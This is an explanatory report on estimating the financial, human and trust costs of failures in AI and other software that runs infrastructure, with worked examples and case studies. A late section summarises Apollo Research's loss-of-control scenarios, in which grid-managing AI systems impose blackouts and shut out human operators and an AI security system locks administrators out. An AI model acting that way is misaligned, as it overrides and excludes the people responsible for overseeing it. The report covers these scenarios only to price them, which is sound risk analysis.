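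Some victims might have died within days anyway, in which case a fall in deaths should follow the early rise. In Spain, the estimate for the whole week was 72 excess deaths (interval −202 to 319), which fits this explanation but is too uncertain to confirm it. In New York, the risk of death remained slightly raised for the rest of August, which suggests that the blackout killed people who would otherwise have lived for at least several more weeks.

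*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, supports the New York result. In homes that lost power, deaths were about 25% higher within seven days and about 10% higher within 30 days. The total excess still grew after the first week, from about 1.75 days' worth of normal deaths (25% of 7) to about three days' worth (10% of 30).

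Counting only deaths also leaves out most of the people a failure harms. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) partly addresses this by assigning injuries values that can be compared with the value of a death. If a serious injury counts for a tenth as much as a death, an outage with two deaths and 50 serious injuries has a human cost equal to seven deaths, or about $99 million. Fear, pain and missed treatment are harder to value. Some deaths may also come years after a failure, as with the suicides linked to Horizon, the British Post Office's faulty accounting software.

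An estimate should report deaths and injuries separately before converting them into money. In the base case, an uncaught failure would cost $16 million and cause an expected 0.24 deaths. At $14.2 million per death, the total is $19.4 million, and the expected cost rises from $16,000 to $19,400 a year. A regulator who prefers a different value per death can substitute it without redoing the rest of the estimate. The EPA's concern about false certainty is a good reason to give a range for the number of deaths as well, but leaving the value of those deaths out of the monetary total has the same effect as setting it to zero.

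## Counting the loss of public trust

A failure can keep costing money after service is restored and the victims have been counted. If a bank's fraud model wrongly blocks payments for a day, some customers will carry more cash afterwards, a few will change banks, and a regulator may order the bank to switch off the model.

A trust cost is the cost of what people, firms and regulators do differently after a failure because they now expect less of the system or of those who run it. The definition excludes the direct damage. It also excludes unease that changes nobody's behaviour, which is a real harm but very hard to price. For each group of users:

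trust cost = number who change × how long they do so × (benefit they give up − harm they avoid)

The part in brackets can be negative, because people who stop using a bad system are better off.

### When distrust is worth having

Suppose the utility in the base case has an uncaught failure, and all forty utilities with the same AI forecast lose trust in it and go back to their old program for five years. The forecast saved each of them $24,000 a year, so switching back costs them 40 × 5 × $24,000 = $4.8 million. An uncaught failure happens at that utility once in 1,000 years, so the loss of trust adds $4,800 a year to its expected cost.

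The result changes sign if the engineers were so used to the old program that they caught 99 in 100 of its mistakes. In that case the AI forecast was adding $12,000 a year to each utility's costs, and dropping it saves $2.4 million. The failure is also evidence of how often the trigger occurs. If it shows that the trigger occurs once in 20 years instead of once in 100, the AI forecast costs $80,000 a year, twice as much as the old program in the first example, and the utilities are right to distrust it until the supplier corrects the fault.

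Distrust does harm when it makes people give up something safer or better. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of September 2001 because people drove instead of flying.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

From 1999 the British Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu, whose latent faults sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office trusted the system and demanded the missing money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, obtained more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon data. Fujitsu's staff knew of several bugs and could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the original version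 of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the Post Office scandal, though the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, did not make a definite finding about the cause of every death. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) gives a lower figure of at least seven and also describes bankruptcies, broken families and homelessness.

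By 30 September 2026 the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is about £124,000 each. At that point, 13% of the claims received were still unsettled. The total is only a rough guide to the harm, because many claimants accepted a fixed sum of £75,000. The Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* describes a new appeal for people who took that sum and believe they were owed more, and a separate process for people whose records no longer exist.

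The trust costs of the Horizon scandal come from how others responded to it, and exclude compensation to Horizon's victims, which pays for the direct damage. Fujitsu said in January 2024 that it would stop bidding for new government contracts while the inquiry continued. The government has also ordered an investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon, and has paid over £9 million to users of one such program, Capture. Much of this distrust is useful because it helps identify earlier victims.

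Public distrust of Horizon would have been more useful sooner. *Computer Weekly* reported subpostmasters' complaints about the system in May 2009, and prosecutions continued for several more years. At the average rate for the whole period, each year of earlier distrust would have prevented more than 50 convictions. English courts made Horizon harder to challenge by presuming that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it was not. Horizon was ordinary software, but a customer wrongly accused because of a bank's fraud model would face a similar problem, with even less chance of finding the fault.

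### Cruise in San Francisco

The robotaxi company Cruise lost its regulator's trust within three weeks. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The car's software misclassified the accident as a side collision, and the car dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not at first showing it the part of the video with the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had described the dragging aloud. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and later admitted to federal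 prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis.

When General Motors left the Cruise business, its shareholders lost what the business would have been worth if it had continued, which may have been very little. The more than $10 billion that General Motors had already spent on Cruise should not be counted as a cost of lost trust, because that money was gone either way. Cruise was losing well over $1 billion a year, and General Motors expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving. It attributed the decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition.

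Cruise's departure cost the public the value of the rides that no other company replaced, minus the harm avoided by removing cars with a fault that could have dragged someone else. Waymo probably replaced many of Cruise's rides, since it was providing about 10,000 paid rides a week in 2023 and more than 150,000 by the end of 2024. An analyst therefore has to estimate how much later robotaxis reached people because Cruise left, and the accident was only part of the reason it left.

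The effect of the software fault is also hard to separate from the effect of how Cruise reported the facts. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, the DMV might still have suspended the permit until the company corrected the software, but it would have had one less reason to prolong the suspension. An estimate for a similar company could use two scenarios, with a suspension of a few months after full disclosure and a much longer one after a misleading report.

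### Japan after Fukushima

Distrust can also lead to deaths. After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan's other reactors closed for inspections, and most could not reopen for years while regulators wrote new safety rules and local governments withheld their consent. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by more than a third in some regions.

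Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated how many people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes properly. The regions had depended on nuclear power to different degrees, so their prices rose by different amounts. The economists first estimated how much less electricity people used when the price rose. They then compared deaths at the same temperature under different prices. In simplified form:

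death rate = usual pattern for the city and season + effect of temperature + β × price × cold

Here β measures how much more dangerous cold weather becomes when electricity costs more. The study estimated 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country had been affected at the same rate, the total would have been about 4,600.

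Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident, based on their estimate of 1,280 deaths from the shutdown and a count of 1,232 from the evacuation. Fukushima prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the indirect effects of the disaster, including the earthquake and tsunami, so the conclusion now depends on extending the result from 21 cities to the whole country. The abstract of the journal version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), omits the comparison but keeps the finding that higher prices led to more deaths in very cold weather.

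Other researchers dispute how much of the effect came through prices. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the government's campaigns to save electricity raised deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. It attributed most of the fall in electricity use to incentives other than price. Both studies support the view that the shutdown was dangerous, but adding their death tolls could count some people twice. Neither toll includes deaths from the extra air pollution.

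Comparing the shutdown with the accident is also problematic because the people who died after the accident would have died whether or not Japan closed its other reactors. The benefit of the shutdown was a lower chance of a second accident. If each further accident would also have killed 2,300 people, the shutdown would have had to prevent two in four years to offset the 4,600 deaths it may have caused. That seems unlikely, although this comparison leaves out the many people another accident would have forced from their homes. An analyst should likewise compare the harm caused by a long ban on an AI system after a failure with the harm it prevented before deciding that the ban was justified.

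### Share prices, usage, surveys and rules

An event study estimates how much of a change in a company's share price came from a particular event:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement that day

CrowdStrike's shares fell by about 11% on 19 July 2024, the day of its faulty update, while the American market fell by a little under 1%. If the shares normally move in line with the market, the abnormal return was about −10%, or more than $8 billion of the company's value. By the end of the year, the shares were almost exactly at their pre-outage price, but the market had risen by 6%, so the abnormal return was about −6%. The longer period gives investors time to learn more, but it also includes more unrelated news.

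Both figures cover only the losses of CrowdStrike's shareholders, and those losses reflect the lawsuits they expected as well as lost trust. The method also doesn't work for a public body such as the Post Office, which has no traded shares.

Changes in use are closer to the definition of a trust cost. Four months after its outage, CrowdStrike reported a gross retention rate (the share of existing subscription revenue it kept) of 97%, down less than half a percentage point. But many customers had long contracts, and the company had offered affected customers extra products on favourable terms. Usage is even weaker evidence for a power grid, because most customers cannot switch to another one. They are more likely to show their distrust by buying generators.

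Surveys can include people who cannot stop using a service, but opinions and behaviour can change differently. The American motoring organisation AAA found that 68% of US drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023 and 66% a year later, after the Cruise accident. An analyst using only these surveys would have concluded that the accident did not harm trust, even though Cruise lost its permit because of it.

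An analyst can estimate the cost of new rules directly. Suppose that after a failure a regulator requires a second engineer to check every AI forecast, which costs each of forty utilities $50,000 a year. If the check halves the share of failures that the fallback misses, it saves each utility's customers $8,000 a year. The net cost is 40 × ($50,000 − $8,000) = $1.68 million a year. If the regulator had planned to introduce the rule in three years anyway, the analyst should count the net cost for only those three years.

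### Is trust lost more easily than it is gained?

The cost of losing public trust depends partly on how easily trust recovers. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power station would change their trust in its managers. The bad news generally had a much larger effect than the good news. The only good news with a very strong effect was that a board of local citizens had the legal power to close the plant.

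The students were predicting their own reactions, and the good and bad items did not match in size. A report of a serious accident is a bigger event than another year without one. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found the same asymmetry, but people's existing attitudes explained part of it. The asymmetry Slovic found may therefore be stronger for a technology that people already dislike.

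In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) measured behaviour instead. Players in a laboratory game repeatedly chose whether to pass money to a partner, who at first kept it and later returned a fair share every time. Trust recovered after a series of fair rounds, but if the partner had also lied about what he would do, it never fully recovered, even with an apology and a promise. A game among strangers is very different from a power grid, but the result fits what happened to Cruise and suggests that concealment may affect how long trust is lost more than the failure does.

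The loss can be much larger if the operator lies about the failure. Suppose 100 customers stop using a service and half of those still away return each year. Over ten years, they miss about 200 customer-years of use. If the operator lies and 20 of them never come back as a result, while the other 80 return at the same rate, the total is about 360. An analyst who does not know how the operator would behave after a failure could report both totals.

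### The US outages of November 2026

Within a week, failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the network behind the ground stop gave Americans several reasons for distrust, though officials said the failures were unconnected. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Americans to think of the JPMorgan disruption as a vaccine with mild side effects, according to Radar Online's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) quotes a wealth manager, Ronald Gestiehr, who expected no significant effect on consumer confidence or on how most people manage their money. Both views are plausible, but neither man gave data to support his, and both work in or oversee finance.

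The polls from the following days measure worry. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans thought major outages had become more frequent and 65% were worried about major cyberattacks. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46% thought the glitches were no coincidence. Without answers to the same questions from October, nobody can tell how much of this was new. General trust was already low. Al-Aqidi's *America's outages expose a crisis of trust* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans trusted the federal government only some of the time and 17% never did. ABA Banking Journal's *Survey* (2024) reports that only about one in four had much confidence in banks that year.

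A broader measure, the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, even rose by 7.3% in November, as ABA Banking Journal also reports. This is weak support for Gestiehr, because the index also responds to prices and jobs, and many of the interviews probably took place before the outages.

Sales figures suggest that some people changed their behaviour. The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* reports a surge in sales of water, batteries and long-lasting food at Costco, which had sold out of most of its expensive generators online by 15 November. The survival retailer Survival Frog reported a 450% rise in sales from 27 October to 16 November, according to Black Enterprise's *Americans Stockpile Emergency Supplies Amid Wave Of Tech Outages* (2026). But that period began before the first of these outages, on 12 November, so something else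 may have caused part of the rise. Black Enterprise also dates the generator shortage to the start of November, before the outages.

Most of this spending is not a loss. A family that buys $100 of tinned food can eat it later and will be better prepared for the next blackout. Generators are a more mixed benefit because they can cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

Bank withdrawals would be better evidence about trust in banks, but neither banks nor regulators appear to have published any figures. Bessent's interviewer mentioned reports of customers taking out cash. CBS News' *Colorado mom rethinks how to prepare for emergencies during bank outage* describes one woman who wanted her son to carry cash. Some people may simply have been following advice. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, told readers to keep more cash in case their bank was down for a day or two.

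Even good withdrawal data would need a baseline. J.D. Power had found in March that 20% of retail bank customers had moved money away from their main bank within three months, up from 17% a year earlier, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Survey* (2026). A poll of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points at that level, so a rise to 22% after the outages could be due to chance. A bank could get a clearer answer by comparing customers whose payments failed with similar customers whose payments went through.

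### When lost sales are already in the total

An analyst can easily count a trust cost twice, because the lost sales may already be in the financial total. Delta's loss from the 2025 government shutdown, for example, included postponed bookings, so adding a separate cost for nervous travellers would count those bookings again.

Suppose a faulty fraud model drives 10,000 customers away from a bank. Each would have brought in $200 of profit a year for five years, so the bank loses $10 million. It also expects a $15 million fine, and its market value falls by $25 million. Each customer spends three hours moving to another bank, which at $20 an hour comes to $600,000 in total.

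| | Cost to the bank | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Lost customers | $10 million | None, if rival banks earn the same profit |
| Fine | $15 million | None, because it is a transfer |
| Customers' time | None | $0.6 million |
| Fall in market value | Already counted above | Already counted above |
| Total | $25 million | $0.6 million |

Adding the fall in market value as well would double the estimate of the bank's cost from the correct $25 million to $50 million. Even $25 million would overstate the cost to society by a factor of about 40.

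One way to avoid counting the same loss twice is to choose a date, such as the day the service returns to normal, and count changes in behaviour as trust costs only after it. The financial total then has to stop at the same date. Deaths can also be counted twice, so if distrust makes people give up a safer option, any resulting deaths belong in the count of lives lost, and the trust cost should include only the other losses.

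## Adding up the estimate and testing it

An analyst can combine a failure rate, a fallback and a cost for each kind of loss into a complete estimate. In the base case, where an AI forecast is used as advice, the expected cost is 0.01 triggers a year × 0.1 missed × $16 million (800 megawatt-hours at $20,000 each) = $16,000 a year.

### From one utility to ten

If the utility gives the system direct control and operators catch only half of its failures, the expected cost rises to $80,000 a year.

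Suppose nine neighbours then adopt the same model on the same terms, and any event that triggers the fault does so at all ten utilities. They cannot borrow power or repair crews from one another, so they take six hours to restore supply instead of two. Each utility's loss triples to $48 million, and a joint failure costs $480 million:

0.01 × 0.5 × $480,000,000 = $2.4 million a year, or $240,000 per utility

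| Change | Effect on cost per utility | Expected cost per utility, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | None | $16,000 |
| Weaker human checking (operators miss half, not a tenth) | × 5 | $80,000 |
| Slower recovery (six hours, not two) | × 3 | $240,000 |

The two effects multiply, so the savings from reversing each one can't be added together. Better checking alone would cut the cost per utility from $240,000 to $48,000, saving $192,000. Faster recovery alone would cut it to $80,000, saving $160,000. These savings sum to $352,000, more than the original cost, because both include some of the same losses.

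The expected cost also doesn't show whether the ten control rooms tend to miss the failure together. If they all catch it or all miss it, a $480 million loss happens once in 200 years. If each room independently has an even chance of catching it, and recovery is just as slow when only some rooms miss it, the expected cost is the same. But all ten would then miss it only once in 1,024 triggers, or about once in 100,000 years. The first case is probably closer to reality, because the operators have the same screens and face the same storm.

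Slower recovery can also raise the cost of failures that AI did not cause. The insurer Allianz Commercial calls this an "AI-dependency loss" in a framework described in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). For example, suppose a utility has an ordinary $16 million outage once every 20 years. If staff who rarely work without the AI system take 50% longer to restore supply, the expected extra cost is 0.05 × $8 million = $400,000 a year. That is more than the $240,000 from the AI system's own fault, and an analyst who lists only AI failures would miss it.

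### Testing the inputs

Sensitivity testing means changing the inputs to see how much the result moves. The simplest version changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. The ranges here are invented, except for the high trigger rate, which follows the 3/n rule for 100 years without a failure, and the values per megawatt-hour, which roughly span the published figures.

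| Input | Low | Central | High | Expected cost per year, ten utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers per year | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | $0.7 million to $7.2 million |
| Share of failures missed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | $1.0 million to $4.3 million |
| Hours to restore supply | 3 | 6 | 12 | $1.2 million to $4.8 million |
| Value per megawatt-hour | $10,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 | $1.2 million to $4.2 million |

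The trigger rate matters most, so better evidence about it would narrow the estimate more than another survey of customers.

Setting every input to its low value gives $72,000 a year, and setting every input to its high value gives $45 million. All four are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. If their errors are independent, an analyst can combine the ranges by taking the logarithm of each input's high value divided by its central value, squaring these, adding them and taking the square root:

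√((ln 3)² + (ln 1.8)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.75)²) ≈ 1.53

Since e^1.53 is about 4.6, the high estimate is 4.6 × $2.4 million, or about $11 million. The same steps with the low values give about $0.4 million.

The errors may not be independent, because a freezing night can make failures both harder to catch and slower to repair. Suppose half the triggers come on easy nights, when operators miss a tenth of failures and a joint failure costs $240 million. The other half come on hard nights, when operators miss nine in ten and a joint failure costs $720 million. Operators still miss half of failures overall, and the two costs still average $480 million. But the expected cost is now 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.1 × $240 million + 0.5 × 0.9 × $720 million) = $3.36 million a year, 40% more than the $2.4 million you get by multiplying the averages.

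The central inputs also have to be averages rather than middle values. If an analyst thinks a trigger is equally likely to come once in 10 years or once in 1,000, the average rate is (0.1 + 0.001)/2 per year, or about once in 20 years. Using the middle value of once in 100 years would make the expected cost about five times too low.

### Adding deaths and trust

If the ten utilities, with 300,000 customers each, fail together, 3 million people lose power for six hours, or 18 million person-hours. At 0.4 excess deaths per million person-hours, a joint failure kills about seven people. With one such failure every 200 years, the expected toll is 0.036 deaths a year, or about $510,000 a year at $14.2 million per death. The margins of error in the New York and Spanish blackout studies allow for about one to 13 deaths per failure. The true number may be even higher, because six hours is long enough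 to drain many home medical equipment batteries.

For the trust cost, suppose all ten utilities go back to their old program for five years after a joint failure. The old program's failures cost each utility's customers $40,000 a year, so they avoid $200,000 a year each in expected losses. But they give up whatever the AI system was saving in other ways, such as cheaper reserve power. If that was $500,000 a year, the trust cost is:

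10 × 5 × ($500,000 − $200,000) = $15 million per failure, or $75,000 a year

If the saving was only $100,000, the result is −$25,000 a year.

| Line | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial losses | $0.4 million | $2.4 million | $11 million |
| Deaths | $0.08 million | $0.51 million | $0.93 million |
| Trust | −$0.03 million | $0.08 million | $0.18 million |

The central figures add up to about $3.0 million a year. The ranges should not be added this way, because those for deaths and trust assume the central failure rate. If triggers are three times as common, the financial losses and the cost of deaths triple, but the trust cost turns negative, because each utility that goes back to its old program avoids $680,000 a year in expected losses and gives up $500,000.

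### A one-in-10,000 chance

The estimate so far contains one size of disaster. Now add an event with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 and a cost of $100 billion:

0.0001 × $100,000,000,000 = $10 million a year

This one line is about four times the financial losses from all the joint failures, and more than three times the financial losses, deaths and trust costs together.

The probability is invented, but the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which works on insurance for AI, has published an estimate of a loss this size. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports AIUC's estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, and trillions more if insurers withdrew cover and businesses turned away from AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that the $100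 billion is a risk scenario, not a forecast. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance.

A loss of $100 billion comes to about $33,000 for each of these ten utilities' 3 million customers. That is too much to be their loss alone, so the failure would have to spread much further. A national estimate should therefore include the event only once. If 30 similar groups of utilities shared the model and each put the full $10 million in its own estimate, the national total would include the same disaster 30 times.

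No operating record is long enough to settle the probability. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 years takes 30,000 years without such an event. For a $100 billion loss, an annual probability of one in 1,000 gives an expected cost of $100 million a year, while one in 100,000 gives $1 million. The analyst's choice of probability therefore changes the total far more than the estimates of restoration times and the value of electricity do.

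### Heavy tails in blackouts and cyber losses

A pattern of losses has a heavy tail if a few extreme events account for much of the total. A common way to describe one is a power law, in which the chance that a loss is larger than x falls in proportion to a power of x:

P(loss > x) = (x₀/x)^a

Here x₀ is the smallest loss that follows the pattern, and a is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

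*Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) fits power laws to many data sets, including the number of customers affected by each of 211 American blackouts between 1984 and 2002. The result for the larger blackouts corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. A blackout ten times as large is therefore about 20 times as rare (10^1.3 ≈ 20), so each tenfold step up in size contributes about half as much to the average as the step before. The power law was plausible, but the data could not rule out alternatives such as a log-normal curve, which has fewer very large events.

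Data breaches appear to have a heavier tail. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2010), Maillart and Sornette estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in each breach. A breach ten times as large is only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size contributes about twice as much to the average as the one before. With an exponent of 1 or less, the average is infinite unless something limits the largest loss. The analyst therefore has to choose a limit, and that choice largely determines the answer.

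Both studies counted people or records, not money. If a blackout's cost rises faster than the number of customers affected, the distribution of costs has a heavier tail than the distribution of customers. With the invented exponent of 1.5 from the joint-failure example, a blackout that affects ten times as many customers costs about 32 times as much. It is also 20 times as rare, so larger blackouts contribute more to the average cost than smaller ones. Neither dataset covers AI failures, but an AI system that can black out a region puts the same customers at risk.

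### An average, a range and a worst case

The ten utilities' expected financial loss, including the catastrophe, is $12.4 million a year, but in more than 99% of years they lose nothing. Over 30 years they have about an 86% chance of having neither a joint failure nor the catastrophe, so an operator who averaged its own losses over that period would most likely get zero.

Insurers face the same problem with storms and earthquakes, and they usually report both the average loss and the losses expected at long return periods. A 1-in-100-year loss has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. Verisk's *Modeling insured catastrophe losses* explains that the average annual loss comes from tens of thousands of simulated years, and that losses in most years fall below it. Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* puts the 1-in-100-year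 insured loss from natural catastrophes worldwide at $477 billion and the 1-in-250-year loss at $606 billion.

Those two figures are only about three and four times the average, probably because a bad year for storms in one place often coincides with a quiet year elsewhere. The ten utilities have no such protection:

| Measure | Financial loss, ten utilities |
|---|---|
| Average year | $12.4 million |
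| 1-in-100-year loss | Zero |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $480 million |
| 1-in-10,000-year loss | $100 billion |

All the losses fall in the worst 1% of years, so the 1-in-100-year loss is zero, and a regulator who asked only for that figure would conclude that there was no risk. The average loss in those worst years does show the risk. It is the average annual loss of $12.4 million divided by 0.01, or $1.24 billion. A careful estimate gives the annual average, the range from the sensitivity tests, and a worst case whose probability the analyst states separately, so that readers can substitute their own.

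### Lloyd's and the American grid

The same tests apply to published estimates. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack on the American power grid. Malware lies dormant in generator control rooms for months, then damages 50 generators and cuts power to 93 million people. Half the area gets power back within three days, but some places wait two weeks or more.

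| Version | Days without power, averaged over the region | Direct loss of business revenue | Lost economic output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 3.78 | $60.9 billion | $243 billion |
| Middle | 8.08 | $130.2 billion | $544 billion |
| Most severe | 13.83 | $222.8 billion | $1,024 billion |

Lost output divided by electricity not supplied is about $26,000 per megawatt-hour in the middle version and $28,000 in the most severe, both fairly close to the base case's $20,000. The mildest version gives $34,000, but its figure for electricity not supplied does not fit the pattern of the other two and may be an error.

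The direct losses rise at a constant rate of about $16 billion per day without power, so the calculation leaves out both the savings as people adapt and the extra harm when food and fuel run out. The total economic loss is at least four times the direct loss, and it depends on assumptions such as exports stopping completely and both labour productivity and consumption halving in the affected areas. For ordinary air traffic delays, the Joint Economic Committee's figures implied indirect losses of only about a third of the direct ones. A long blackout probably spreads further through the economy than a late flight, but most of the $243 billion comes from the model's indirect losses.

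Lloyd's expected deaths to rise but left them out of its economic total. At 0.4 deaths per million person-hours, the mildest version of the blackout would kill about 3,400 people, a loss of about $48 billion at the current US value of a statistical life. That rate comes from much shorter blackouts, so it may be too low for a two-week one.

Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but placed it within the 1-in-200-year benchmark for events that insurers must be able to survive. If its yearly chance is one in 200, the mildest version has an expected cost of $1.2 billion a year and the most severe $5.1 billion. The report also estimates that power interruptions cost the United States about $96 billion in an average year, with a range of $36 billion to $156 billion. Two-thirds of that comes from interruptions of five minutes or less. On these numbers, ordinary outages cost far more on average than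 the catastrophe, the opposite of the ten-utility example. The extreme event may not dominate the total even when costs have a heavy tail, so its share needs to be calculated.

### Lloyd's and the payment system

Lloyd's (2023) went a step further and published probabilities for a cyberattack on a major payment system. It estimated that an attack would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, averaged across three levels of severity, and put the expected loss at $140 billion. The three levels have probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%, which add up to 3.94%. Multiplying that by $3.5 trillion gives $138 billion, close to the published expected loss.

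It is unclear whether the $140 billion is a yearly figure. Lloyd's describes its probabilities as chances over the next five years, but it also describes 3.32% as one in 30 years, which is a yearly chance of about 3.3%. An event that happens once in 30 years has about a 16% chance of happening within five. The expected cost is about $140 billion a year if the percentages are yearly, and about $28 billion a year if they cover five years.

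The result also depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. The extreme version costs $16 trillion, about seven times as much as the mildest, and Lloyd's estimates that it is about 28 times less likely. If the probability instead fell with the exponent of 0.7 from the data breaches, a loss of at least $16 trillion would have a probability of about 1%. Counting that loss as $16 trillion would add about $160 billion to the expected loss, more than the whole published figure.

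*Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, acknowledges that few past events are available to guide such figures. It also says that a systemic attack would be difficult because most payment firms run their own software and may have few dependencies in common. That protection would weaken if many of them came to rely on one AI fraud model, so an analyst cannot simply reuse the 2023 probabilities.

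### A power disruption priced at $2.26 trillion

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, priced 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. In one of them, AI systems that manage electricity grids impose longer and longer blackouts to balance supply and demand, and some shut out human operators. The authors assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months, and they valued each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000:

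Low: 82 million MWh × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion

High: 246 million MWh × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion

The published figure of $2.26 trillion is the midpoint between the report's high estimate and its low estimate, which the report misprints as $0.82 billion instead of $0.82 trillion. Using the middle value of each input instead, a shortage of 10% of demand and a price of $12,500, gives $2.05 trillion. The published figure is higher because the high estimate pairs the largest shortage with the highest price. The low and high prices both come from estimates for outages of 8 to 16 hours, although the scenario lasts three months. The total also leaves out deaths and damaged equipment.

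The $2.26 trillion is the cost of one event, not an expected yearly cost, because Stix and colleagues explicitly chose not to estimate how likely any scenario was. If the yearly chance were one in 1,000, the expected cost would be $2.26 billion a year. Even at one in 226,000, it would be $10 million a year, as much as the catastrophe in the ten-utility example.

Such estimates can be rough. In a second infrastructure scenario, an AI security system locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and government networks. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost at $13.3 trillion, the midpoint of a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. They got the range by scaling up the damage from two hurricanes, Sandy and Maria, to the whole United States, even though hurricanes destroy houses and roads and a locked computer system does not.

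These are weak estimates of cost, but Stix and colleagues needed them only to place the scenarios on a chart of severity. The chart uses a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, on which doubling a loss raises its score by about two points. An error large enough to make an insurance premium badly wrong would therefore barely change a scenario's position on the chart.

### Gartner's prediction for 2028

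The consultancy Gartner predicts in *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) that such a shutdown will happen by 2028, in systems that control physical equipment. The prediction is about probability, and Gartner gave no cost. A shutdown could plausibly occur if a model that predicts electricity demand mistook a change in demand for instability and disconnected whole regions unnecessarily.

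Gartner's press release does not explain how the company reached its prediction, give a probability or define a shutdown. It directs paying clients to a fuller document. CybersecAsia criticised Gartner for not giving its method and argued that AI errors alone rarely cause infrastructure failures, which more often involve poorly managed accounts and weak separation between networks.

An analyst can still ask what failure rate the prediction implies. The G20 includes 19 individual countries, which together had about 55 country-years left between February 2026 and the end of 2028. If Gartner was 90% confident, and every country has the same independent risk, the rate is:

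1 − e^(−55λ) = 0.9, so λ ≈ 0.042 a year

That is once in about 24 years for any one country, or once in about 80 years at 50% confidence. A prediction that sounds dramatic for the G20 can therefore imply a fairly low rate for each member. But nobody can choose a cost to multiply by that rate without a definition of a shutdown, since closing one port for an hour and blacking out a country for a day could both count.

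### Insurers' work on AI losses

Insurers have strong reasons to build better models, and several published work on this in 2026. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes a framework from the risk-modelling company CyberCube that sorts AI losses into six families of events. One covers physical harm, including "critical infrastructure misdirection", and another covers failures of AI suppliers that many firms depend on. Analysts can use the list to check whether an estimate has missed a kind of fault.

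A numerical estimate requires data on exposure. Laux and colleagues explain that these data are hard to get because a scan from outside can show that a company uses a particular AI model, but not easily what the company uses it for. An insurer may therefore know that 50 utilities have the same supplier without knowing whether the model writes their emails or controls their substations.

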